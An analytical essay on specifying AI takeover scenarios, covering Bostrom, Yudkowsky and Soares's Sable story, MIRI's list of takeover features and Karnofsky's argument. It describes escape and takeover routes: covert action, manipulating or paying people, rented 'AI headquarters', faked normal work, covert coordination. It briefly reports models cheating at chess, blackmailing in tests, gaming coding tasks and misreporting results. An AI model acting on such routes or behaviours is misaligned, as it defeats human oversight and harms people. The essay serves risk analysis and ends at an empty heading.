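# How to specify what a superintelligence could do: capabilities, resources, access and limits in scenarios of AI influence

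## What a scenario must state, and why vague ones cannot be assessed

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. No such system exists yet. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have since argued about what such a machine could bring about, and in particular whether it could take power from people who wanted to keep it. They mostly argue through scenarios. A scenario describes a sequence of events in which an AI system with stated properties tries to bring something about. Many scenarios state very few properties, which makes it hard to know what believing them would involve.

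### One claim, filled in twice

Take the claim that a superintelligence could talk its way into control of a company. Suppose the system runs on an isolated server and can only exchange text with one employee in the accounts department, for two hours. She knows that she is talking to an AI, her colleagues have warned her that it may try to manipulate her, and she can close the window whenever she likes. Even if she believed everything the system typed, she could not hand over the company, because directors, shareholders and banks control it. The system would have to get her to do something else, such as connect the server to the office network, and then persuade other people who have not agreed to anything. A takeover looks unlikely in this scenario, mostly for reasons that have little to do with the system's intelligence.

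In another version, the same system has spent a year as daily adviser to all nine directors. It drafts the board papers and keeps a record of every meeting. Directors ask it questions in private, so it has learned who distrusts whom. Its advice has made the company money, and the board has got used to following it. When it recommends a new chief executive who will consult it on every large decision, the board could easily approve. A capable human chief of staff might achieve the same, so this version doesn't require extraordinary powers of persuasion. It is unclear whether this amounts to control, since the system owns nothing and the directors could still switch it off, so a scenario must also state what outcome it means.

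What changed between the two versions is the specification, the part of a scenario that sets out what the system is and what it faces. It has five parts:

- Capability is how well the system performs a given kind of task under given conditions, compared with a named human group. Here it is the same in both versions.
- Resources are what the system can spend or use: computing power, copies of itself, money, machines, human helpers and time. Two hours became a year.
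- Access covers the people, networks, accounts, information and physical equipment that the system can reach at the start. One employee became nine directors and their papers.
- Constraints limit the system whatever its capability. Physical law is one, and so are slow experiments and narrow channels. The employee reads at her own speed, and the board votes only when it meets.
- Opposition means the people, institutions and other AI systems that would resist, together with what they know and can do. The employee expects manipulation. The directors don't, though an auditor or a large shareholder might.

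Two people who argue only about how intelligent the system is are arguing about the one item that did not change.

### What "superintelligence" has meant

That item is hard to specify. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term standard, applied it to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that he used "strong superintelligence" in the same book for something far beyond the combined intellect of all humanity. A system could outperform every individual human and still fall far short of that second standard.

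Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his third chapter, describes and annotates them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The speed and collective forms differ even on simple tasks. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

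The forms of superintelligence also differ in what they could do in the company. During the two-hour chat, a fast system can think at length between the employee's keystrokes, but it cannot make her read faster, and a thousand copies still have only one person to talk to. Only higher quality of thought would give it arguments that a good human talker lacks. Having many copies helps more with the board, because each director can talk to a copy that knows what the other directors have heard. Bostrom thought the forms differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach", since any of them could eventually build the others. That may be right, but building them takes time and computing power, so a scenario that relies on this step has to give the system both.

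*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), gives a more exact definition. It compares the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence reliably outperforms them in a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 cut-off is needed because better tools make humans more capable, and without it the experts could first build a superintelligence and then have it do the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference. They set it aside, partly because it may be a much harder test to pass.

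This improves on "greatly exceeds" because it names the human group, its tools and its deadline, but it is still a comparison and does not settle whether the system succeeds. Ten thousand experts could spend a decade preparing for two hours with one wary employee and fail nearly every time, so a system could beat them by failing slightly less often. The time clause can also be too strict. A tenth of a year is about five weeks, and a board that meets once a month will not build up a year's trust in an adviser in that time, however quickly the adviser thinks. Genewein and colleagues themselves warn that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent".

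### Why one overall level is not enough

It is tempting to repair the definition by giving the system a score. The best-developed proposal is the Legg-Hutter measure, which Genewein and colleagues use as loose formal grounding. For an agent $\pi$ it is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where the sum runs over all computable environments $\mu$, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. Simple environments therefore weigh more. The result is a weighted average, and two agents with the same average can differ enormously on any one task. Someone who wants to know whether a system could win over a board needs the term for boards. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may have jagged profiles, far above humans at some tasks and close to them or below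 at others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single intelligence score means much. Any score needs a list of task types and a weight for each, and for every set of choices that gives a system a score of 3.56, another that is about equally plausible gives a very different one. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few humans would make. On this view, a system that makes a silly error may still have outstanding general ability, and a brilliant result in one area does not justify conclusions about another.

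In November 2026, for example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The same month, the research group Epoch AI published a test of six recent models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

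In an earlier round in October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded the models against the points on which Epoch would judge a human, and the two leaders met 65% of them. In one failure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the two leaders, ran a pilot experiment with so small a token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. The systems did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that called for judgement. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time.

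The comparison is limited because a mathematician worked with Claude on the proof, whereas the Epoch models worked alone. A machine can also check whether a proof is right, which is rare for other work, and Epoch is only one employer with a handful of tasks. Even so, overall scores would have been a poor guide. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but Hong put Astra 17 points behind on the real tasks. The order can also change between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but lost to it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

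None of these tests measured the ability to persuade people, which is a common omission. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judges Fable 5.2 to be almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, but explicitly excludes dealing with other people. Even such a favorable judgment is therefore not evidence of how well the model would deal with a company's board.

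A superintelligence would by definition beat groups of experts at virtually everything, but not necessarily by the same margin. It could be a million times faster than humans at algebra and only slightly better than they are at calming a suspicious director. *Superintelligence 8*, the same reading group's summary of Bostrom's sixth chapter, lists separate "superpowers", including strategizing, social manipulation, hacking and technology research, and notes that AI systems might have very different skill profiles. A scenario should say which of these superpowers the system has and how strong each one is.

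### What vagueness costs

If an argument doesn't define "intelligence", the word's meaning can change partway through. Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, argued that Bostrom's case depends on such a change. Fodor finds three meanings in Bostrom's book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks humans do, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. A rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence makes sense if intelligence is a single quantity. The full set of superpowers follows if the system can already do everything humans can. Strange fixed goals, such as filling the universe with paperclips, are most believable in a system that only predicts and plans. In Fodor's view, no single meaning makes all three claims plausible together.

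Part of this holds up well. The weakest part is the claim that broad ability is unlikely to grow fast because it is not a single thing. A commenter replied at the time that a system could improve itself in several ways at once. Many abilities also tend to improve together, though unevenly, as effective computing power increases. This measure combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year.

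The company claim involves a smaller shift of the same kind. People often move without noticing from "better at persuasion than any human", which is a comparison, to "able to persuade anyone of anything", which describes an unlimited ability.

Evidence also cannot count against a vague claim. Suppose a very capable model spends two hours with a hundred wary employees and persuades none of them. A believer can answer that it was not a superintelligence, or that it needed more time. If it persuades thirty, the believer counts that as support. A claim with numbers could turn out false. An example is the claim that a system at the level of the best human negotiators would get at least one in ten such employees to break a written rule. Concrete milestones also make claims testable. One such milestone is self-sufficient AI, meaning systems with enough physical infrastructure to maintain and increase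 their own numbers without human labour.

Probability estimates are also hard to compare when the scenario is vague. Two directors might each put the chance of an AI takeover of their firm at 20%, one imagining the isolated server and the other the trusted adviser. Their numbers match by coincidence, and if they compared specifications, they might find that they disagree about nearly everything. Two other directors with very different numbers might disagree only about the access they assumed the AI would have.

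For anyone responsible for a real system, the worst problem with a vague scenario is probably that no precaution follows from it. The company can guard against the two-hour chat by keeping the channel narrow and requiring a second person to approve anything the employee does afterwards. Those measures would do almost nothing about the adviser. To guard against the adviser, the board would want independent advice on large decisions and someone outside its circle who reads what the system tells each director. Neither set of precautions follows from "a superintelligence could take over the company", and that claim may leave people thinking that nothing would help.

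### How fair are the complaints?

Fodor later criticized three arguments for AI takeover more broadly, by Ajeya Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, for passing too quickly over practical matters: whether more thinking speeds up science, how anyone would build new weapons, and how an AI would get large groups of people to follow it. The number of scientific papers has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious matching acceleration in progress. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. Great leaders won loyalty partly by their presence, which a system confined to text or video would lack. Governments can also freeze a system's money.

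This is a fair list of gaps in the specification. Factories, materials and test results are resources, and a scenario that needs them should specify where they come from. The Riemann proof does not weaken the point, since it required no laboratory. The historical comparisons prove less, because human engineers built the F-35 at human speed and under peacetime budgets, and its timetable does not show how fast the same work could be done. Not every scenario needs a Napoleon, either, since the adviser only needs nine people to keep a habit they already have.

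Fodor's critique uses one generic term for the AI in all three arguments and treats the differences as unimportant. But Karnofsky's argument requires only AIs of roughly human ability, in very large numbers, while Yudkowsky's assumes far greater cognitive power, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. For example, doubts about whether an AI could invent unknown technology count against Yudkowsky's argument more than Karnofsky's.

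Chin (2025) argues in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that people mostly describe the risk of extinction from AI in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms" and seldom give the steps by which present systems could become a catastrophic threat. That is a fair description of much of the debate, but it combines two requests, one for an account of how AI becomes so capable and one for an account of what it then does. A scenario can meet the second request while assuming the capability.

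Chin's remedy is to trace step-by-step pathways from hazard to harm and to sort risks along seven dimensions. These don't specify the central detail of how capable the model is, or compared with whom. The competence dimension records only whether harm comes from a model's abilities or from its failures, and the starting hazard for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks is just a model with capabilities in that area.

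Some people think it is a mistake to demand precision. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), uses the analogy of a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. A thing can be dangerous before anyone has defined it, but people who know no chemistry still know things like what fires feed on and which way the wind is carrying them, and they use this knowledge to decide where to run. A more ambitious reply is that one can foresee how a contest with a superintelligence will end without foreseeing any of the moves.

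## The view that the outcome is predictable but the route is not

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known defenders of that reply. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares has led. They often compare a contest with a superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A person playing Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. It would be a mistake to see hope in the player's inability to name those moves, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people who ask for the exact steps of an AI takeover are making the same mistake.

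*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* divides predictions into hard calls and easy calls, a distinction Adler (2025) explains in a review of the book. Hard calls include when superintelligence will arrive, which technique will produce it and what steps it would take against people, because small changes in the world could change the answers. An easy call is about the final state, such as predicting that an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, even though nobody can follow the molecules.

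For chess, one can put a number on the easy call. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a newsletter essay from 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave Stockfish's rating as 3545 and that of Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, as 2839. The Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, converts the gap into an expected score per game:

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_{\text{opponent}}-R_{\text{player}})/400}}$$

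A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. With a rating gap of 706, Carlsen could expect about 0.017 points a game, equivalent to three or four draws and no wins in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because engines and people mostly earn their ratings in separate pools. The formula uses only the two players' ratings, each of which summarizes a long record of earlier games, and no information about openings or sacrifices.

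### Vingean uncertainty

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being more confident about the result than about the moves that lead to it. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell told Vinge that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

The article *Vingean uncertainty* explains the idea through Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by making those moves. Its programmers played worse than it did, so they could not have predicted each move, but they still knew that it would try to win. Yampolskiy (2019) offers a formal proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system.

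It may seem odd that someone can be unsure of every step and sure of the total. The article answers with an imaginary second player, RandomBlue. Before each move, an observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to choose each legal option. RandomBlue then draws its move at random from that list. The observer's forecast for the next move is therefore identical for the two players, but nobody would expect them to do equally well. If $q(m)$ is the probability that the observer gives to move $m$, then

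$$\sum_m q(m)\Pr(\text{win}\mid m\text{ chosen by Deep Blue})>\sum_m q(m)\Pr(\text{win}\mid m\text{ drawn at random})$$

The observer assigns the same probabilities to Deep Blue's moves as to RandomBlue's, but learns more from seeing Deep Blue's. When Deep Blue makes a move that looked poor, the observer should suspect that the move is better than it looked, since Deep Blue examined the alternatives and preferred this one. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The difference between the two players grows over the game because Deep Blue keeps choosing well. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out every line of play, and so would not find the result easier to predict than the moves.

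Knowing an agent's aim and skill can therefore justify confidence about a result. This seems logically right to me, and it refutes the idea that people can know nothing about minds better than their own. But it applies only where skill can decide the result. The article mentions an exception for extremely simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best possible play. Any careful adult, for example, can draw at noughts and crosses against any opponent. The isolated server with one employee is an attempt to make a system's situation resemble that game.

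### Scenarios as proofs of possibility

Given all this, one might expect MIRI to avoid scenarios. It does call predicting the details of a takeover "a relatively doomed venture", but MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) gives scenarios two more modest uses. They can prove that a class of events is possible, and they can set "rough lower bounds" on what a superintelligence might do. They also help against comfortable assumptions, such as the belief that governments would have time to respond. MIRI then lists features that it considers relatively likely:

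- The system acts covertly until it is confident of succeeding. Anything it does in the open before then serves mainly to distract people or sow chaos.
- It improves its own software and acquires more and better hardware, or builds new AIs with the same objective.
- It manipulates people where it needs their help. This can be as plain as paying someone online for a task without revealing what the task is for.
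- It does research, by drawing new conclusions from the scientific literature and by running experiments, both simulated and physical.
- It builds microorganisms or tiny machines that copy themselves, which can grow into large-scale infrastructure or serve as a weapon.
- It does things that nobody foresaw, partly because surprises are harder to defend against.

These are mostly things the system does once it is under way. MIRI does not specify how much hardware the system has at the start, whom it can reach or who is watching it, though covert action depends heavily on who is watching. The last item follows from Vingean uncertainty, but nobody can check it or prepare for it specifically.

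The lower bound comes from biology. Algae are in effect solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and a population can double in less than a day. Trees make building material largely out of air. Organisms fall far short of the theoretical limits of energy efficiency and material strength, so physics permits better machines. MIRI concludes that a superintelligence could at least match the engineering found in nature, including organisms that replace human work, which would be enough to displace humans rapidly. It expects any period in which the superintelligence still needs people to be brief, because people will already have handed much of their infrastructure to AI and will help to build more for pay.

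One gram of algae that doubled every day would weigh about a thousand tonnes after thirty days. Real algae run short of light or nutrients long before they cover the planet, but the example shows that a physical system can copy itself quickly from sunlight and common materials. It doesn't show how long a designer would need to make a new machine of this kind, or what laboratory the work would require. Birds had already shown that flight was possible when Leonardo da Vinci drew flying machines in the fifteenth century, and powered aeroplanes came some four hundred years later. Leonardo was right that people could build flying machines but wrong that the wings would flap, which fits MIRI's view that the outcome is easier to predict than the route. However, nobody could have worked out from birds when aeroplanes would arrive, and a scenario in which humans have a year to react depends on that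 kind of timing. A superintelligence would presumably need far less than four centuries, but how much less depends on what it can test and build, which can't be inferred from the algae.

### The story of Sable

The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a takeover story in which a fictional company, Galvanic, trains an AI called Sable. The video channel AI in Context later retold the story and published a comparison with the book. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's description of Sable's starting abilities and resources. Sable has a long-term memory and reasons mostly in strings of numbers, not in a human language. It also performs better the more machines it runs on, which the book compares to 200,000 brains sharing memories. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI) for sixteen hours, on a set of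 mathematics problems. In that time it produces over a trillion units of thought, which would take a person fourteen thousand years to think if each were worth one English word.

During this run, Sable develops new ways of thinking, and safety training that worked on Galvanic's earlier models no longer works as intended. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but holds back because a proof would attract attention. Its preferences then survive further training. By the next phase, it has escaped the company's control and works through many copies. It gains influence over the smaller model that Galvanic makes from it, and it builds narrower, obedient versions of itself, including one for biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes the disease as a laboratory-made form of cancer. Sable reaches superintelligence only late in the story, and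 humanity dies out.

For most of the plot, the system that gains power isn't yet a superintelligence. It becomes one through its many copies, its start inside a leading AI company and people's failure to notice in time. A reader could dispute each of these and still accept that a superintelligence would win a fair fight.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a forecast. On the book's website, *Resources for Part II* warns against fixing on one narrative, because any single path soon becomes unlikely as choices accumulate, even if each choice is plausible. *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that the story illustrates how the abstract arguments in the book's first part fit together, and that the case rests on those arguments. They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write. They expect the real future to be full of strange details that readers would find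 hard to believe in fiction, so they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". According to *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they also chose an especially slow and comprehensible course of events. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

The website sketches other ways the story could begin. In one, AI progress stalls for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. In another, AI spreads gradually through the economy without a breakthrough. People patch each problem as it appears, and on an ordinary day the world passes the point at which coordinated AIs would succeed if they tried. Yudkowsky and Soares think ten or a hundred stories with the same ending would be more convincing than one.

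Stories that reach the same ending by different routes are evidence that the outcome is predictable only if the writers did not pick the ending. AI in Context changed a good deal in its forty-minute version. Its Sable reasons in text, runs as separate copies and adjusts its own weights, much like a scaled-up version of current models, and the makers conclude that a risky scenario may not need a major change in design. This helps check whether the plot depends on exotic technology, but the writers could still choose the ending. A hundred chess games against Stockfish are evidence because the players can't decide the results beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to a real test by inviting unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story in which all goes well. In their experience, the AI in such stories is either unrealistically easy to align (to give the aims its makers intend)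 or unrealistically powerless. The two sides disagree about when an AI is unrealistically powerless, and they could settle part of that disagreement by writing down the AI's resources and access.

Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, complained of premises that the book does not fully explain. Collier later narrowed this criticism in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the review, arguing that the scenario makes sense only with a radical discontinuity between the first AI of general human ability and the systems before it. The gradual opening on the website partly answers this, since it needs no sudden leap in technology. But it still needs a point before which the AIs would lose and after which they would win, and they must give no warning before then that is strong enough to make people act. The website's notes on Part II also say that the story has only one AI as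 smart as Sable "in part because it's realistic". This is a large assumption, because other systems of similar ability might help Sable, fight it or report it, and each would change the story.

### What makes chess predictable

Several features of chess make the loser easy to predict: the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, they start with equal material, and there is a long record of results. Few of these features apply to a contest between an AI and humanity, though their absence does not always favour the humans.

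Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A more general system may have no such boundary. Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, reported an experiment in which researchers set AI models to play against Stockfish, and some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, cheated to win. Nobody has a complete list of legal moves for the world, which probably gives a more capable system more ways to succeed, as MIRI says. But people's confidence about chess comes from games played within the rules, so it cannot simply transfer to a setting without a known set of rules.

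Timothy B. Lee's essay stresses the role of information. A chess engine can look ahead because it knows the exact position and the effect of each move, while a general planning a battle knows neither. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials to find a good light bulb filament, and thinking harder about the first one would not have revealed how the others behaved. A reader commented on the essay that chess is itself far too large to search completely, so engines rely on learned judgement much as people do. The reader added that AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, beats almost all humans although each side hides its forces from the other. This is a good answer to the claim that hidden information alone protects people. But StarCraft still has fixed rules and balanced starting positions, and a program can practise it in simulation as often as its makers can afford, whereas no one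 can practise taking over the world.

Chess gives each side the same sixteen pieces, but in these scenarios people start with the power stations, factories and armies, and the AI starts with whatever the scenario provides. A large enough handicap changes the forecast even in chess, where amateurs have beaten strong engines that started without a queen. Those who think the outcome is predictable can answer that the AI will not be short of resources for long, since people are handing it more of the economy each year. They may be right, but that is a forecast about what people will do, and chess provides no evidence for it.

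The most important difference may be that Stockfish's rating is based on games it has played, while no superintelligence has ever competed against humanity. Scott Alexander, summarising the basic case for danger in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, gives the nearest thing to a precedent, which is that humans displaced chimpanzees and other animals through greater intelligence. But that is only one case, and the humans also had hands, numbers and many thousands of years. Lawfare's review lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions that the book leaves open.

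*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning because it has extra material. The article concludes that an AI can beat humans easily overall while misjudging some positions, so it need not be best at everything to take over. This is a fair objection to taking comfort from the uneven abilities of current models. The same positions show that the state of the board can sometimes protect a weaker player, however good the opponent is.

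The prediction that the ice cube will melt also depends on conditions. It holds in a cup of water at room temperature but not in a freezer, and physicists can make it without tracking the molecules because the specification includes the temperature. The easy call about superintelligence is likewise strong only under certain conditions. If a system has an aim, is far better than its opponents at everything relevant, and can reach at least one course of action that would succeed, it will probably find one. The two-hour chat with the accounts employee may offer no such course, but a year as adviser to nine directors very likely does.

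### Whether anything could count against it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a different objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares have no theory that makes testable predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence. They do not ask for a hostile superintelligence as evidence. When language models turned out to be mostly friendly and easy to instruct, they write, Yudkowsky and Soares answered that their theory had always allowed for this. They compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence. Barnett and colleagues have a stake in the answer, because they founded the AI company Mechanize and its critics tell them that their work will destroy the world.

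Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence, including models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or fed users' delusions. They hold that this behavior fits their theory of alien drives better than it fits the view that AIs are easy to make nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human. This dispute is about what an AI would aim at. We can learn little from a model cheating on a coding test about whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity, which is the part of the case that the chess comparison is meant to support.

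The standard reply to questions about the route is that a theory can predict the end of a process without predicting the middle. This is often true, but people who can foresee an end can usually say something about the approach to it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where the asteroid will be next month. Yudkowsky and Soares claim less than this. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, they accept that trend lines in AI often continue, but say that nobody knows which point on the line brings which ability until people run the system and find out. This modesty about timing is reasonable, but it also means that if a powerful AI tried to take over and failed, a believer could always say that it had not yet reached the necessary level.

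A commenter on the Mechanize essay objected that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. Alexander makes the related point that people who demand an exact model of when and why AI will be dangerous don't demand one for other worries, such as AI eroding social trust. Both are right that a claim can be true before anyone can test it, and the opposite claim, that humans would keep control of a superintelligence, is just as untested.

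Parts of the chess argument could be tested now if its supporters specified them. They might predict that each stronger generation of models will defeat the same team of defenders more often, given the same starting access and budget. If success stopped rising while ability kept growing, that would be evidence that something other than skill decides such contests. It would weaken the claim that the outcome is predictable without refuting it, since a later system might still overcome whatever had limited the earlier ones.

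Adler is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares but thinks certainty is the wrong standard, because even a one or two percent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone would be an outlandish risk to accept if people could do anything about it. Someone who takes this position doesn't need the comparison with Stockfish, but does need a reason to put the chance at two percent rather than 0.02 percent.

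## The view that a scenario should state the minimum a given harm requires

On this view, a scenario should start from a named harm and state the minimum an AI would need to cause it. This is one way to choose between two percent and 0.02 percent.

"The minimum" can mean conditions that are sufficient to bring the harm about or conditions that are necessary for it to happen. In the company, a year of private access to nine trusting directors may be sufficient for an AI to choose the next chief executive. It is not necessary, because the AI might instead win over a majority shareholder who can replace the board. Lawful control, at least, does seem to require that somebody with authority over the company cooperates, knowingly or not. That cooperation is far from sufficient, since directors routinely sign papers without giving up control of the company.

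Showing that a set of conditions is sufficient proves that the harm can happen wherever those conditions can occur together, and one convincing case is enough to show this. The set is a minimum if removing any condition makes it insufficient. Showing that a condition is necessary proves that the harm cannot happen without it, so defenders know what to block. Necessity is harder to show because it requires ruling out every route that avoids the condition, including routes nobody has thought of.

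Neither proof gives a probability. If $H$ is the harm, $S$ the event that a sufficient set is in place and $N$ the event that a necessary set is, then

$$\Pr(S)\le\Pr(H)\le\Pr(N)$$

The sets give lower and upper bounds on the probability of the harm, but someone still has to estimate $\Pr(S)$ and $\Pr(N)$ from other evidence, and the bounds may be far apart. In practice, people usually show only that a set makes the harm likely, which reduces the lower bound from $\Pr(S)$ to $\Pr(H\mid S)\Pr(S)$.

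### Human ability in very large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a well-known argument for a sufficient set in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). By defeat he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He leaves aside why AIs would want to do this. He supposes that people, for some weird reason, keep building AI systems with human-like research and planning abilities, and that these systems coordinate to overthrow humanity. He then asks whether the AIs would win.

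He mentions Bostrom's superpowers, then makes the argument without them, supposing only that each AI can do what a person could do working remotely from a computer. Dropping superhuman ability makes the argument stronger because it depends on less. Readers who doubt that any mind could be far beyond ours, or who think such minds are a long way off, can't dismiss the danger on those grounds. And if AIs of human ability could win, a superintelligence with the same resources presumably could too.

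Karnofsky relies on the number of AIs instead. He estimates that the computing power that trained the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could then increase their number by earning money, renting more hardware and finding cheaper ways to run. He compares them to a population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to take down civilization using only the internet. Such a population would still be worrying even if none of its members were smarter than a clever human.

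Karnofsky agrees that people who recognised the threat could make things harder for the AIs by switching off the servers or attacking the few places where most of them stand. The AIs therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can run servers and factories safely. Human allies, won over by deception, threats or an honest promise of good treatment later, could rent it for them. On paper it would belong to humans, so the authorities might not notice. AIs that already run on a company's machines could also fake the signs of ordinary work, and AIs that already operate military drones might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government. From the headquarters they would build up money, allies and weapons until the AIs working elsewhere could safely join in.

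This assumes access to the internet, money, poorly secured servers and people willing to help. Karnofsky expects most of that access to arise without any plotting, because companies will profit from putting AIs everywhere. He thinks running only a few AIs would still be dangerous, since one that escaped through a security hole could rent unused computers and copy itself onto them. He describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman.

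He says less about opposition. He expects warning signs, but points out that in revolutions people avoid doomed attacks until they see a real chance, then move quickly. There is little good work on what governments would do at that point. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds extensive work on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has begun to study this with exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

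Critics of Karnofsky's argument mostly attack the assumption that the AIs coordinate. The companies that own these AIs would have strong reasons to monitor them, probably using other AIs for much of the work. AIs at rival firms would also need a way to learn each other's aims and build trust. Karnofsky suggests that they could open email accounts and write to one another, but an overseer could read the emails or pose as a fellow conspirator. The AIs might use better methods, such as inspecting each other's code, but people could use those methods too. Conditions that make it easy for AIs to conspire may therefore also help people catch them.

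Karnofsky can fairly answer that he only asked what would happen if the AIs did coordinate, but his conclusion depends more on that assumption than on the numbers. The assumption adds AIs to the attacking side and removes the ones that people would have used for surveillance, cyberdefence and weapons. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs and so keep each other in check, and he replies that this balance of power doesn't help if the AIs all side together. He is right about that, but the balance of power is still a serious objection if we don't assume they will.

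Historical examples support both sides. Most slave revolts failed because owners expected them and took precautions, though Haiti's is the great exception. But small Spanish forces brought down the Aztec and Inca empires. The Spanish had many local allies, as Karnofsky's AIs would hope to, but neither example suggests that the larger population usually wins.

It is also doubtful that anyone could put hundreds of millions of new workers to good use within a year, because a new product needs prototypes, trials and customers before it earns anything. States racing each other for AI might move much of the computing power to military work, in guarded sites with their own power supply. That would undermine Karnofsky's picture of a busy commercial workforce, but the sites would make an excellent headquarters for the AIs. The AIs also could not wait forever, because people would keep building new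 ones, and one of those might strike first and expose the rest.

I think Karnofsky's set is probably sufficient if it includes everything he uses: human-level skill, huge numbers of AIs, worldwide coordination and somewhere safe from shutdown. The numbers alone are not enough. He does show that a scenario can be dangerous without superhuman ability, so anyone who writes one should say whether the harm depends on such ability.

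### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

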